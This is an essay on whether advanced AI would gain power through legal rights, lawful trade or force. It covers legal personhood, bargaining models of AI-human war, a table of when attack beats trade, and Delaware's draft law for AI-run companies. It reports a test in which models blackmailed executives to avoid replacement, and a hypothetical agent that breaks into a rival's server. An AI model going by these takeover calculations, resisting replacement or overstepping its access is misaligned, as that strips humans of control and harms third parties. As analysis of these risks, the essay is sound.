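# Would advanced AI gain power through law or through force? Legal standing, takeover and political control

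## What it would mean for an AI to hold power

Most power over people in a modern state rests on law. A tax inspector can demand money, a judge can dissolve a marriage and a board of directors can close a factory because a statute, constitution or charter gives them the right to, and because nearly everyone goes along with it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have no such right, and the law treats them as property. Some researchers nevertheless expect AI systems to surpass humans at most kinds of work, and they disagree about whether such systems might come to rule by winning legal rights, by steering the humans who already have them, or by force. Legislatures can prevent AI systems from gaining power through legal rights by refusing to grant them any, but that refusal would do little to protect people from a takeover by force.

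### Formal authority and actual control

Formal authority is the decision-making power that law assigns to a person or body. Actual control is the ability to determine what happens, whoever has the formal authority. For example, a minister of transport may only have time to sign her decisions, all of which a civil servant drafts after reading the files. A court that wanted to know who closed a railway line would look for the minister's signature, even though the civil servant determined whether it closed. The minister has formal authority, but the civil servant has actual control.

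The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned this everyday observation into a model ("real authority" is their term for actual control). A superior and a subordinate must choose one project or none, and at the start neither knows which projects are any good. The superior studies the matter and learns the facts with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. A superior who knows the facts picks the project she likes best. A superior who does not know them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. The subordinate therefore decides with probability

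(1 − E) × e

Suppose a minister masters one file in ten and her civil servant masters nine in ten. The minister decides the 10 per cent of cases she has mastered. The civil servant decides those he has mastered and she has not, which is 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), without either of them disobeying or deceiving the other. In the remaining 9 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

Signing unread files can even be sensible. Let B be the value to the minister of her own favourite project, and αB the value to her of the civil servant's favourite, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his aims agree with hers. Before one subtracts the cost of her own homework, she can expect

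E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

and the second term is a gain for her as long as α is above zero. She also keeps the right to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole assume that a superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, and that she holds back only because he knows more and wants roughly what she wants. Overload and urgency loosen her grip without touching that right. The model takes the degree of agreement as given, however, so it does not describe an adviser who conceals that his aims are quite different from hers. Nor does it describe one whom the minister can no longer overrule.

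English public law already treats too much deference as a fault. An authority with discretion must consider each case individually and may not restrict its own discretion. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that proposes law reform for England and Wales, raises the worry that officials will follow AI outputs out of habit and so restrict their discretion in practice. The paper leaves open where reasonable reliance ends, and reliance on human experts has long raised the same difficulty.

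### Legal persons

An entity has legal standing when the law recognises it as able to hold rights, duties or powers. (Lawyers also use "standing" for the narrower question of who may bring a particular lawsuit.) A legal person is anything the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, such as a human being or a company. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle that commonly includes the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Companies do not have the same rights as humans, and legal systems have created other bundles for temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

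The law treats anything that is not a legal person as an object. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) surveyed the law and found that AI systems were classified as objects everywhere lawmakers or courts had addressed the question. When an object causes damage, courts look for a responsible person, such as the owner, manufacturer or user.

Writers on AI usually compare it to a company, but the comparison is weaker than it seems. A company is not human, yet it owns land, hires people and may outlive its founders. However, Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons that law creates, such as companies, from persons that law merely recognises, such as human beings. A company comes into being when the state registers it, and it acts only through the decisions of humans. Even when a river is called a legal person, the person is, strictly speaking,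 an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river.

The distinction also determines who can undo the arrangement. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, point out that a state can dissolve the corporations it has created, but no state may revoke the fundamental rights of a natural person. Giving an AI the legal status of a company would therefore provide an off-switch, but only for its legal powers. Dissolution would end the company's power to own property and make contracts, but it would not stop a program running on somebody's servers, which the state might still have to find.

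The conflict would be sharper for an AI with the status of a natural person. Alexander and Simon name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark among those who fear that rights would make a dangerous system harder to shut down. They answer that courts could permit a reversible suspension, which stores the system intact, on the same grounds as quarantine or detention before trial. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They do not advocate such rights for any current system.

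### Growing rich and governing

An entity can have private-law rights without political rights, or the reverse. Private-law rights are the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Political rights are the rights to vote, stand for election and hold public office. A company usually has only private-law rights, however wealthy it is. But it can spend its money on lobbyists, newspapers and campaigns, so private-law rights bring influence over those who govern. Some legal scholars favour giving AI the same private-law rights as a basis for bargaining with it. An AI with those rights would be in much the same position as a company.

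Discussions of AI rights often conflate legal rights with power. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's, which may not vote, own property or enter contracts independently, and concludes that Emma is completely disenfranchised. That is a fair description of Emma's situation, but these rights differ greatly in the power they would give Emma. Property rights would let Emma accumulate wealth without limit. The right to vote would give Emma one vote among millions, unless its owner could run a million copies and register each of them. Only public office would let Emma make decisions that bind other people.

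In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask what would entitle a machine to political membership. They start from John Rawls's view that a full and equal member of society is anyone who has a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a conception of the good life. They argue that neither capacity requires feelings, so a machine without inner experience could in principle qualify. They do not think today's systems have either capacity, or that later ones will acquire them by accident; somebody would have to build them in. Even then, they would not simply give the machine the rights of a human citizen, because it would differ too much from a human in what makes it the same individual over time and in what it needs to go on existing.

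### The basic argument

With these terms the case for thinking that an AI must choose between law and force takes five steps.

1. To govern people peacefully is to make decisions that they accept as binding without coercion.
2. In a modern state, law confers that acceptance.
3. No AI system has legal standing.
4. An AI that is to govern must therefore obtain legal standing, act through humans who have it, or use force.
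5. These routes exclude one another: an AI that can get what it wants through law has no use for force, and one that resorts to force has given up on law.

The opening premise is close to a definition, since a decree has no effect if everyone ignores it. The economist Herbert Simon, whom Aghion and Tirole quote, held that a boss has authority over a worker only as far as the worker permits, a range he called the "area of acceptance".

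Law generally leads people to accept power, but the exceptions matter here. People also obey preachers, doctors and navigation apps. A navigation app has no legal power over drivers, but it can still send a thousand of them down the same side street.

The premise about legal standing holds as of October 2026, despite what AI systems can do. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe the usual design as a large language model (a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text) inside software that gives it memory, tools and the means to act. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Such agents reason across many fields, pursue complex tasks over long periods and revise their plans when something fails. Anthropic reports that in its own tests, its model Mythos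 Preview found serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and worked out how to exploit them, in almost every case with no human guidance after the opening instruction.

None of this has given an AI agent any legal rights. The Law Commission observes that, because AI lacks legal personality, the legal problems currently concern the humans and companies that use it. Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for a robot named Sophia in 2017, which some commentators attributed to publicity. Alexander and Simon, writing this month, still discuss AI persons as a hypothetical. But legislatures can change their choice not to give AI legal personality, and Delaware already has a plan for companies run by AI.

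The claim that the routes exclude one another is the weakest step. Human politics has many counterexamples. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte won the French presidency in an election in 1848 and kept it through a coup in 1851, using the army that the election had put under his command. An AI might likewise earn money through trade, spend it on persuading or bribing politicians, use the laws they pass for protection, and turn to force only once nobody could resist it.

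In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supposes that an AI compares its favourite plan for taking over the world with its best plan that involves no takeover. The comparison depends on how likely the takeover is to succeed, how much the AI would gain from success, how much it would dislike a failed attempt, and how averse it is to what it would have to do along the way. An AI that finds takeover too risky this year will choose lawful trade. Next year, when it is richer and better connected, it can make the comparison again. Greater wealth would also give it more to lose, so the second comparison could favour either force or law. Its good behaviour in the meantime would not tell an observer which it will choose.

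An AI's reasons for seeking power would depend on its goals. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users do not want. The Law Commission describes a test in which a leading developer gave 16 models simple business tasks at a fictional company. Some of them blackmailed the company's executives when the company planned to replace the models or changed its objectives, despite express instructions not to.

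### What counts as a takeover

The word "takeover" suggests an attack, and much of the disagreement about AI takeover comes from people having different events in mind. Carlsmith calls an AI "takeover-seeking" only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. In the comments under his post, Matthew Barnett, who expects AI systems to do better by law and trade than by war, said he was arguing only against violent takeover, by which he meant gaining power "unlawfully or destructively" in order to control the whole world.

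Another commenter thought this left out much of what people ought to fear. For example, AI systems might devise an ideology so compelling that humans willingly starve so that a robot economy can grow. Or they might design self-replicating factories and bribe some politicians to legalise the heat the factories give off. The factories would spread across the ocean floor until the oceans boiled, and everyone except the politicians, who would be given special protection, would die as a side effect.

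Barnett replied that he would call the ocean case both violent and unlawful, unless bribery were widely legal and nobody had tried to stop the factories. His critic then changed the case to involve lawful lobbying instead of bribes, and argued that coal companies help to melt the ice caps and cause floods, yet we do not usually call that violent. Barnett had already conceded that his argument did not cover a takeover in which humans peacefully and voluntarily hand over control gradually.

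I think most readers would agree that the critic has the stronger argument here, though not because the factories are peaceful in any ordinary sense.

Bribery is a crime, but a statute obtained by bribery remains in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, and until then the factories operate with a valid permit. The project kills nearly everyone, yet it involves no fighting if nobody resists. It might not meet Carlsmith's definition, since the AI systems could be aiming only to build more factories, with no plan to rule anyone.

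The ocean case is horrifying because nobody can undo the outcome, even though the means are lawful and peaceful. A definition of takeover that covers this case has to focus on the outcome. A takeover occurs when AI systems gain control over humanity's future that humans cannot reverse, whether they gain it violently or peacefully.

Three questions therefore apply to any case: who held the formal authority, who held the actual control, and who could reverse the outcome. In the example of the minister and her civil servant, the minister has the formal authority, the civil servant has the actual control, and the minister can reverse the outcome whenever she reads the file. In the example of the ocean factories, the legislature has the formal authority, the AI systems have the actual control, and after some date nobody can reverse the outcome. Until that date political control still exists, meaning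 that elected bodies, courts and the officials answerable to them can direct, limit or stop the use of AI. For example, a court could annul the permit, or the police could shut down the first factory while it was the only one.

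## The claim that even a stronger AI would keep to the law

An AI that can own property and make contracts has a reason to keep the peace as long as humans do something it needs. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who propose such rights, imagine AI systems paying people to maintain data centres. That reason disappears once machines do the maintenance better. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems would respect human property even then, when humans did no useful work and lived on rents and dividends. (Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.)

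### Property as a shared convention

Assadi asks why the rest of the United States does not rob Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win the war that followed. Goodwill towards Alaskans is part of the reason they don't, but he thinks the greater deterrent is that owners everywhere would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they build stop building. Secure property is therefore a focal point, meaning an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to do so. It protects even an owner who is weak, disliked and idle, because robbing him would make everyone else feel less secure.

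Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A world war and a civil war caused some of that decline. The Bolsheviks also robbed the people who were growing the grain, whereas robbing landlords who do no work would not necessarily stop a harvest.

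Filan raised much the same doubt, and Assadi answered with an imaginary economy in which three kinds of AI do all the work. A systems are the weakest, B systems are better, and C systems are the best. If the B and C systems seized the property of the useless humans, the A systems would expect the same treatment once newer models made them useless too. They might refuse to work for the same wages, or threaten to wreck the computers they run on. The C systems would then have a reason to leave humans alone, even though humans could not harm them.

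Assadi would give rights only to later systems with consistent goals, not to current models. Those systems could refuse work, demand wages and hold any property a human can hold. Humans would no longer own the AI systems, but they could own land, chipmakers and data companies. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips, a stock example of a misaligned system, could work, invest and buy paperclips.

The AI systems might still prefer a different convention. Assadi considers three: property for a single superintelligent AI, property only for AIs with superhuman powers of coordination, and property for all AIs but no humans.

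A single AI that outgrew the rest of the world within days would not need to reassure anyone. Whether that could happen depends partly on what economists of AI call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve AI software would make each improvement come faster than the last; if it is below 1, progress would peter out. Assadi thinks the noisy data give roughly even odds that r has recently been above 1. But AI developers also had growing supplies of chips and data in those years, and a sudden explosion in AI capability would leave no time for such growth, so he puts the probability of one at 5 to 10 per cent.

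AIs that coordinated perfectly would not need property rights, because they could agree on who gets what. Assadi replies that bargaining fails even between fully rational parties, who may be unable to reveal their strength without giving away an advantage, or to commit to keeping a deal in the future. AI systems could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

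He considers a convention that excludes only humans unlikely because most divisions between groups never lead to war, and firms that mix humans and AI systems would blur the line between the two. Denying rights to every AI would make that line clearer, and slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the death of the remaining French.

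His argument handles this alternative least well. The A systems are alarmed because they take the robbery to mean that useless owners can lose their property. If they take it to mean only that humans can, they have nothing to fear, and "AIs keep their property" is as easy to recognise as the rule it replaces.

### Wages as a reason to align AI

Property rights would also change which AIs companies want to build. A company that invests heavily in training an AI would lose that investment if the AI kept its own wages. Companies would therefore train only AIs that willingly hand over their earnings, and Assadi expects this to strengthen the commercial incentive to solve alignment.

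Companies would have reason to fear a revolt even without such a law, but Assadi points out that each would bear only a small part of the danger it created. After Nat Turner's slave rebellion in Virginia, which killed slaveholders and others, the state legislature debated abolition, and somebody compared slavery to tiger farming, which is profitable for the farmer but dangerous for the neighbours. Wages would make poor alignment expensive for the company responsible.

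AXRP's host objected that the proposal might amount to a pause in AI development, since few companies would pay to train a worker that can walk away. The host also argued that a company that can make an AI give up its wages can presumably make it do anything else, so humans would not need the protection of property law. Assadi partly agrees. He calls his plan a conditional pause that would take effect only if alignment proved hard, and he suggests that companies could keep a share of each AI's earnings. He also expects AI systems' values to drift over many generations, so property law would matter later even if the first systems were easy to align.

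However, the incentive rewards a company for an AI that makes its payments, which is a narrower goal than "alignment" suggests. An AI that intended to seize power in ten years might still pay on time until then.

### Growing rich as a peaceful takeover

In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett argues against violent takeover on the grounds that an AI could get most of what it wanted by selling its services. He argues that war is wasteful, that the attacker may lose, and that other AI systems would resist a would-be conqueror whether or not they cared about humans. He adds that the advantage of conquest over compromise may shrink as conquest becomes easier, so an AI might decline to take over the world even if it could. He also notes that almost nobody else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered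 him. That observation is weaker than it looks, because police and courts stronger than any of his neighbours protect him.

Barnett would not consider it very bad if AI systems came to own nearly all the world's wealth by lawful means. He imagines silicon robots that behave exactly as humans do and feel happiness and pain in the same way. Since we let humans grow rich lawfully, he sees no reason to stop these robots from doing the same. He thinks anyone who fears a peaceful takeover by other AI systems should be able to name a morally relevant difference from this case.

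His critics can accept that the robots deserve equal treatment and still object to the result. As one of them commented on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, something can be lawful and peaceful without being voluntary. Suppose AI-run firms buy farmland, water and electricity for data centres at prices no farmer or household can match. Every seller agrees. Landowners become rich, but a family that owns nothing and can no longer earn a wage cannot buy food. The economist Amartya Sen argued that something similar happened in Bengal in 1943, when food prices rose faster than the wages of rural labourers even though the province had nearly as much food as in earlier years.

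A legislature that still had political control could prevent this by taxing the firms or rationing land. Barnett's peaceful takeover would be much easier to accept if humans could reverse it, but a takeover is by definition irreversible.

### Why the two sides might fail to agree

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is less hopeful about peace than his work on AI rights might suggest. He uses the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two parties dispute a pot of resources. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the war destroys a fraction d of it. If the AI wins with probability p, it can expect p × (1 − d) from war, and humanity can expect (1 − p) × (1 − d). Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

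p × (1 − d) < AI's share < 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If the two sides are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20 per cent of what they are fighting over, each expects to get 40 per cent by fighting. So both would do better with any deal that gives the AI between 40 and 60 per cent, a range as wide as the share the war would destroy. Rational sides would therefore need a special reason to fight, and Goldstein thinks there are several in the case of AI.

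One obstacle to a bargain is private information. Suppose each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects 56 per cent of the pot from war (0.7 × 0.8), and no division can give both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements because benchmark scores do not translate into odds of victory, nobody has fought an AI before, and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same data. Both sides would also have reason to bluff. People who believe that an AI can only be docile would put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent and see nothing to negotiate.

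Unenforceable promises are a harder problem, because they can cause a war even when both sides know the odds. To illustrate Goldstein's argument with hypothetical numbers, suppose that war destroys a fifth of the pot, and that the AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning this year and will have a 90 per cent chance next year. If humans attack now, they can expect 72 per cent of the pot in both years (0.9 × 0.8). If they wait, they might keep the whole pot this year, but next year the AI could insist on 72 per cent and leave them 28 per cent. Waiting therefore gives them an average of 64 per cent, so they attack. Both sides would do better if the AI took only a quarter of the pot each year, but nothing would hold it to a promise to do so once it was strong.

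Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 followed this logic. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in capability, because rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift. Some deals themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch is in a weaker position in the next negotiation, as are humans who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein recommends property and contract rights because trade makes peace more valuable, but an AI could also use its wealth to buy computing power, so these rights could cause the kind of shift he fears.

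In a war between humans and AI, the two sides would lack the focal points that keep human wars limited. Armies spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, but an AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and perhaps giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, so that any fighting would be over a border.

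Barnett also proposes that AI systems take part in democratic institutions, to help prevent war. A long line of research finds that democracies almost never fight one another, so humans might grant AI systems citizenship in existing states or help them found a democratic state of their own. But that research concerns human voters, and AI systems could copy themselves before an election. Citizenship would also give AI systems political rights and therefore a lawful route to formal authority over humans, which could lead to the peaceful takeover that Barnett's critics fear.

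Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. He says that models of strategic conflict do not apply to humans stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from fighting as the gap in power widens.

### When trade is worth more than attack

Joe Carlsmith's framework, which compares an AI's best takeover plan with its best peaceful one, also applies when the gap in power is wider. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith applies it to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system, with about even odds of getting away with it. Love of her job, a dislike of lying, fear of prison or reluctance to live abroad under a false name could each stop her from stealing.

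Most of these restraints would not hold back an AI that could take over the world easily and by many different methods. It would be unlikely to fail, and if it objected to one method, it could choose another that it did not object to. Even a slight preference for ruling the world could then be enough to make it take over. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of an AI that wants to make one paperclip and conquers the world to make sure that it has succeeded. If conquest carried even a 1 per cent risk that someone would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, it would be much less attractive.

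A simple calculation, which is this reference's own, shows how much depends on strength. Peace pays for the AI when

value of trade > (chance of victory × prize) − cost of fighting

Suppose the AI values each year's income 10 per cent less than the previous year's. Trade with humans brings it 6 units a year, starting now, which is worth 60 today (6 ÷ 0.1). Everything humans own would bring it 10 units a year, which is worth 100. If the AI goes to war for it and loses, it gets nothing, and it pays the cost of fighting whether it wins or loses.

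| AI | Value of trade | Chance of victory | Cost of fighting | Value of attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal to humans | 60 | 50% | 30 | 20 | Trade |
| Equal, with cheap fighting | 60 | 50% | 1 | 49 | Trade |
| Equal, but almost sure to win | 60 | 99% | 30 | 69 | Attack |
| Far stronger | 60 | 99% | 1 | 98 | Attack |

If only the losses from fighting fall, the roughly equal AI still does better by trading. Once its chance of victory passes 90 per cent, it does better by attacking, even if those losses stay high. To keep the far stronger AI peaceful through trade alone, humans would have to offer it something worth more than 98, which is nearly everything they own. A more patient AI would be no easier to keep peaceful, because it would also put a higher value on the property it could seize.

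The far stronger AI could still choose peace because of its values. If it disliked violence enough to subtract a further 40 units from the value of attacking, an attack would be worth only 58 units to it, and it would keep trading.

Carlsmith thinks the first superintelligent AI could plausibly take over alone if progress were extremely fast. He does not consider this obvious, because other capable systems would already exist and some would be guarding it. Humans would then depend on those systems not joining it.

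### The dodo and the city of mice

Assadi's argument includes a harm that the table leaves out, the damage an attack on humans might do to the AI's dealings with other AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, doubt that an attack would do such damage. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that AI systems might want law among themselves but denies that such law must include humans. It argues that human law did not protect the dodo's property, and that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his hens concludes that he will rob his neighbours.

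AI systems might also have ways to trust each other that humans lack. Two AIs could inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third to represent them both. Humans offered such a deal could not tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them. Assadi doubts that AI systems could read each other so well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Present systems are opaque in this way, but Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that later ones might redesign themselves so that they can read each other.

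The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement then describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and every major decision. The mice decide by running across a board marked with the options, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this arrangement would end and that the city would later have different laws, though they don't claim to know how it would end. Although the mice have formal authority, the humans have actual control and can change the rules whenever they become inconvenient. A strong AI could likewise dispossess people while keeping to the law, if it could first get the law amended.

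Assadi thinks that comparisons with animals overlook why humans do not trade with them. People would gladly hire ants to clean the insides of pipes, but ants, unlike humans, cannot understand an offer. He compares humanity to a man selling ice cream on a beach, whose stall Amazon leaves alone even though he understands almost nothing about how Amazon works. But Amazon and the ice-cream seller are both subject to a state that is stronger than either of them, so the comparison is reassuring only if a court could still enforce a judgment against the AI systems.

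Filan objected that if the strong held back for fear that something stronger would later treat them the same way, people who expect superhuman AI should already have stopped eating pork to set a good example, and most have not. Assadi said that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again, but that few people have ever thought about the matter, while AI systems will know from the start that better ones are coming.

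Assadi's better evidence comes from conquest. The British left some Indian princes their lands until after independence, and even the Mongols did not take everything. Tasmania came closest to total dispossession, and there the gap in technology was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a legal system. Assadi infers that humans would be safer if AI systems entered the economy gradually, under existing law, than if a powerful society of AIs arrived all at once.

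The Cherokee fit Assadi's theory less well. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted its farming methods, but the government removed them anyway, under an 1830 act of Congress. Assadi calls this irrational, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the wars that followed were costly. Yet white Americans did not conclude that their own farms would be next. They saw the removal as applying only to Indians, and property among themselves remained secure.

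The two sides disagree about how likely robbing humans is to wreck an AI's dealings with other AIs. To extend the calculation, suppose that humans have nothing left to sell, that the far stronger AI would still gain 98 by robbing them, and that its dealings with other AIs are worth 1,000. It will leave humans alone if the robbery has more than a 9.8 per cent chance of wrecking those dealings. Assadi's argument implies that the chance is higher than that. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it near zero, since AIs that can read one another's intentions need not treat a robbery of humans as a warning.

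A single defector can also cause a convention to fail. In the AXRP interview, Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and Assadi agreed that one seizure would leave the others with less reason to hold back. If 200 AIs each ran that risk independently, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one seizure. Assadi answered that the other AIs might police the offender to protect the system.

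He guessed that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement is 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. He thinks much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group of AIs, that rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy, and he concedes that property rights would do nothing to restrain it.

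## Delaware's plan for companies run by AI, and the states that deny AI personhood

Assadi's plan would let AI systems own property in their own names, which no American state allows. But companies already own property, and company law requires little human involvement. A program that made all of a company's decisions could use the company's money and contracts, even though no legislature had recognised the program as a person.

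### Companies with no human in charge

*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article in favour of AI managers, acknowledges that the directors of an American corporation must currently be human. The limited liability company (LLC), a simpler form popular with small businesses, is more flexible. Its owners, known as members, can put almost any arrangement into a private contract called the operating agreement. In the mid-2010s the law professor Shawn Bayern pointed out that they could agree to have the company do whatever a particular program decided. Legally the program would be a method the members had chosen for making decisions, like a coin toss, and not a manager, even if it could negotiate a lease.

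The members could still change their minds, so Bayern next proposed removing them. The founder puts money into the company, writes the program's role into the operating agreement and then resigns. By default, many states dissolve an LLC after about 90 days without a member, but Bayern argued that some statutes let the operating agreement waive that rule.

Another version uses two companies. One person sets up companies A and B and gives control of each to a different program. She makes each company a member of the other, then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, so neither dissolves, but no human owns any part of either.

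In a 2023 article in *Science*, the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, considered whether an AI agent could run a company without any human in charge. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) summarizes the finding that several states have no clear legal bar to such a company. The lack of a clear bar does not mean that the law allows one. A court might well treat the arrangement as a sham, and other scholars doubt that the legislators who wrote the relevant statutes intended to permit it.

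If one state allowed AI to run companies, companies registered there could operate that way across the country. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal management, including who may manage it and what the managers owe the owners. A bakery that registers in Delaware and sells all its bread in Texas follows Delaware law on who may sit on its board, but Texas law on hygiene, wages and injuries to customers. Without the doctrine, a company that did business in every state might have to follow a different set of rules in each one when choosing its managers.

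The doctrine also lets states compete for registrations, which bring in fees. The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that this competition would make companies run by algorithms very hard to suppress, because a state that banned them would lose business to states that allowed them.

### The Delaware draft

Delaware is the most successful state at attracting company registrations. It has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Its draft law on AI-run companies, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 2 June 2026. It would create a new legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), and a temporary programme, or "regulatory sandbox", in which businesses could try it out.

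An AIC has only one owner, called its member. The member must put in enough cash to make the company "adequately capitalized" and add more when needed to keep it so. The company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. It must also hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. Both people and Delaware businesses could own an AIC, but only businesses could take part in the trial.

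The manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions and pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The agent runs the business and must document every action in a signed record. If the company loses its agent, the member has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime. The member may retrain the agent or change its abilities at any time, and must amend the operating agreement only if the change would make the agreement's summary of the agent incorrect.

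The company's statement of purpose may describe any lawful business except banking, and the company can do whatever is necessary or convenient for that business. It can hold assets and can sue and be sued in its own name, but only the member may start a lawsuit for it. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, a report by the Philadelphia public broadcaster, describes the agent itself as able to own assets and file lawsuits, but under the draft the AI would have no rights of its own. Because the profits would go to the member, the AI would also lack the stake in peace that Salib and Goldstein hope to create by letting AI systems own property.

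The draft closes both routes that Bayern's work opened. An AIC without a member dissolves, regardless of its operating agreement, and one AIC may not be the member of another. But an ordinary Delaware LLC may be the member, and the draft does not require a human to control that LLC, so one AIC could perhaps own another through an LLC. Every application must name a human contact. The officials who admit companies to the trial would probably reject such an arrangement, but they would be free to accept it.

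A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would also sit on it. The governor would choose four more members and the Secretary of State two. Four legislators would attend without a vote. Because the governor also appoints the Secretary of State, the governor's office would control or influence seven of the ten votes. No court could hear an appeal against the committee's decision to admit or refuse a company.

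The programme would last 30 months, and each test could last at most 24. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. During the trial, an AIC could deal only with other organisations, which include government agencies but not individual consumers. It would have to tell them in advance about its liability protection and say that Delaware did not endorse it. The committee could exempt a participant from other state rules if the agency responsible for those rules agreed, but never from criminal or consumer protection law.

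The Secretary of State, or an official acting for her, could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved. She would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law or was about to, had gone beyond the approved purpose, or was harming Delaware's residents. A creditor or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve the AIC.

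The member can normally dissolve the company at any time. The draft prevents the operating agreement from weakening the court's power to dissolve an AIC, but it doesn't protect the member's own power in the same way, so a careless member might sign that power away.

Dissolving the company would not by itself stop the software, so the draft requires each applicant to swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent. The committee must also decide whether the applicant's plan for ending the test is sufficient, but the draft does not require anyone to demonstrate that the agent can be shut down.

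### A company that breaks into a rival's server

Suppose a manufacturer sets up Kestrel Parts LLC, which joins the trial and forms Kestrel AIC to buy and resell spare parts for hospital scanners. The Secretary of State sets the minimum capital at $1 million, and the LLC puts in $3 million. For eight months the AI agent finds suppliers and negotiates with hospitals. After it starts losing contracts to an Ohio company, it breaks into that company's server to copy its prices and accidentally deletes its order records. The Ohio company loses $20 million.

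In an ordinary case, the Ohio company might have to prove that somebody at Kestrel knew about the break-in and intended it. The draft makes this much easier by presuming that an agent intended whatever it did, along with any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the company know anything that the agent can work out from its training. The Ohio company would probably win its case against Kestrel AIC, but Kestrel AIC has only $3 million.

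It would have to pursue the LLC for the other $17 million. An AIC's debts are generally its own, and the member is not liable merely because the AIC was acting on its behalf, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. But the LLC would have to pay if it had used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if it had allowed the AIC to do business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside the statement of purpose.

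Breaking into servers falls outside the business of reselling scanner parts. The LLC also has access to all the AIC's records, so the Ohio company's lawyers would ask whether anyone had been reading the agent's log. Nobody at the LLC might be to blame for a five-minute attack in the middle of the night. If the agent had spent three weeks probing the server and logged each attempt, the LLC would find it much harder to explain why it had not intervened.

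The LLC would also remain liable for its own conduct. If it had chosen an agent known to break into computers, the Ohio company could sue the LLC for negligence without relying on the LLC's position as the member.

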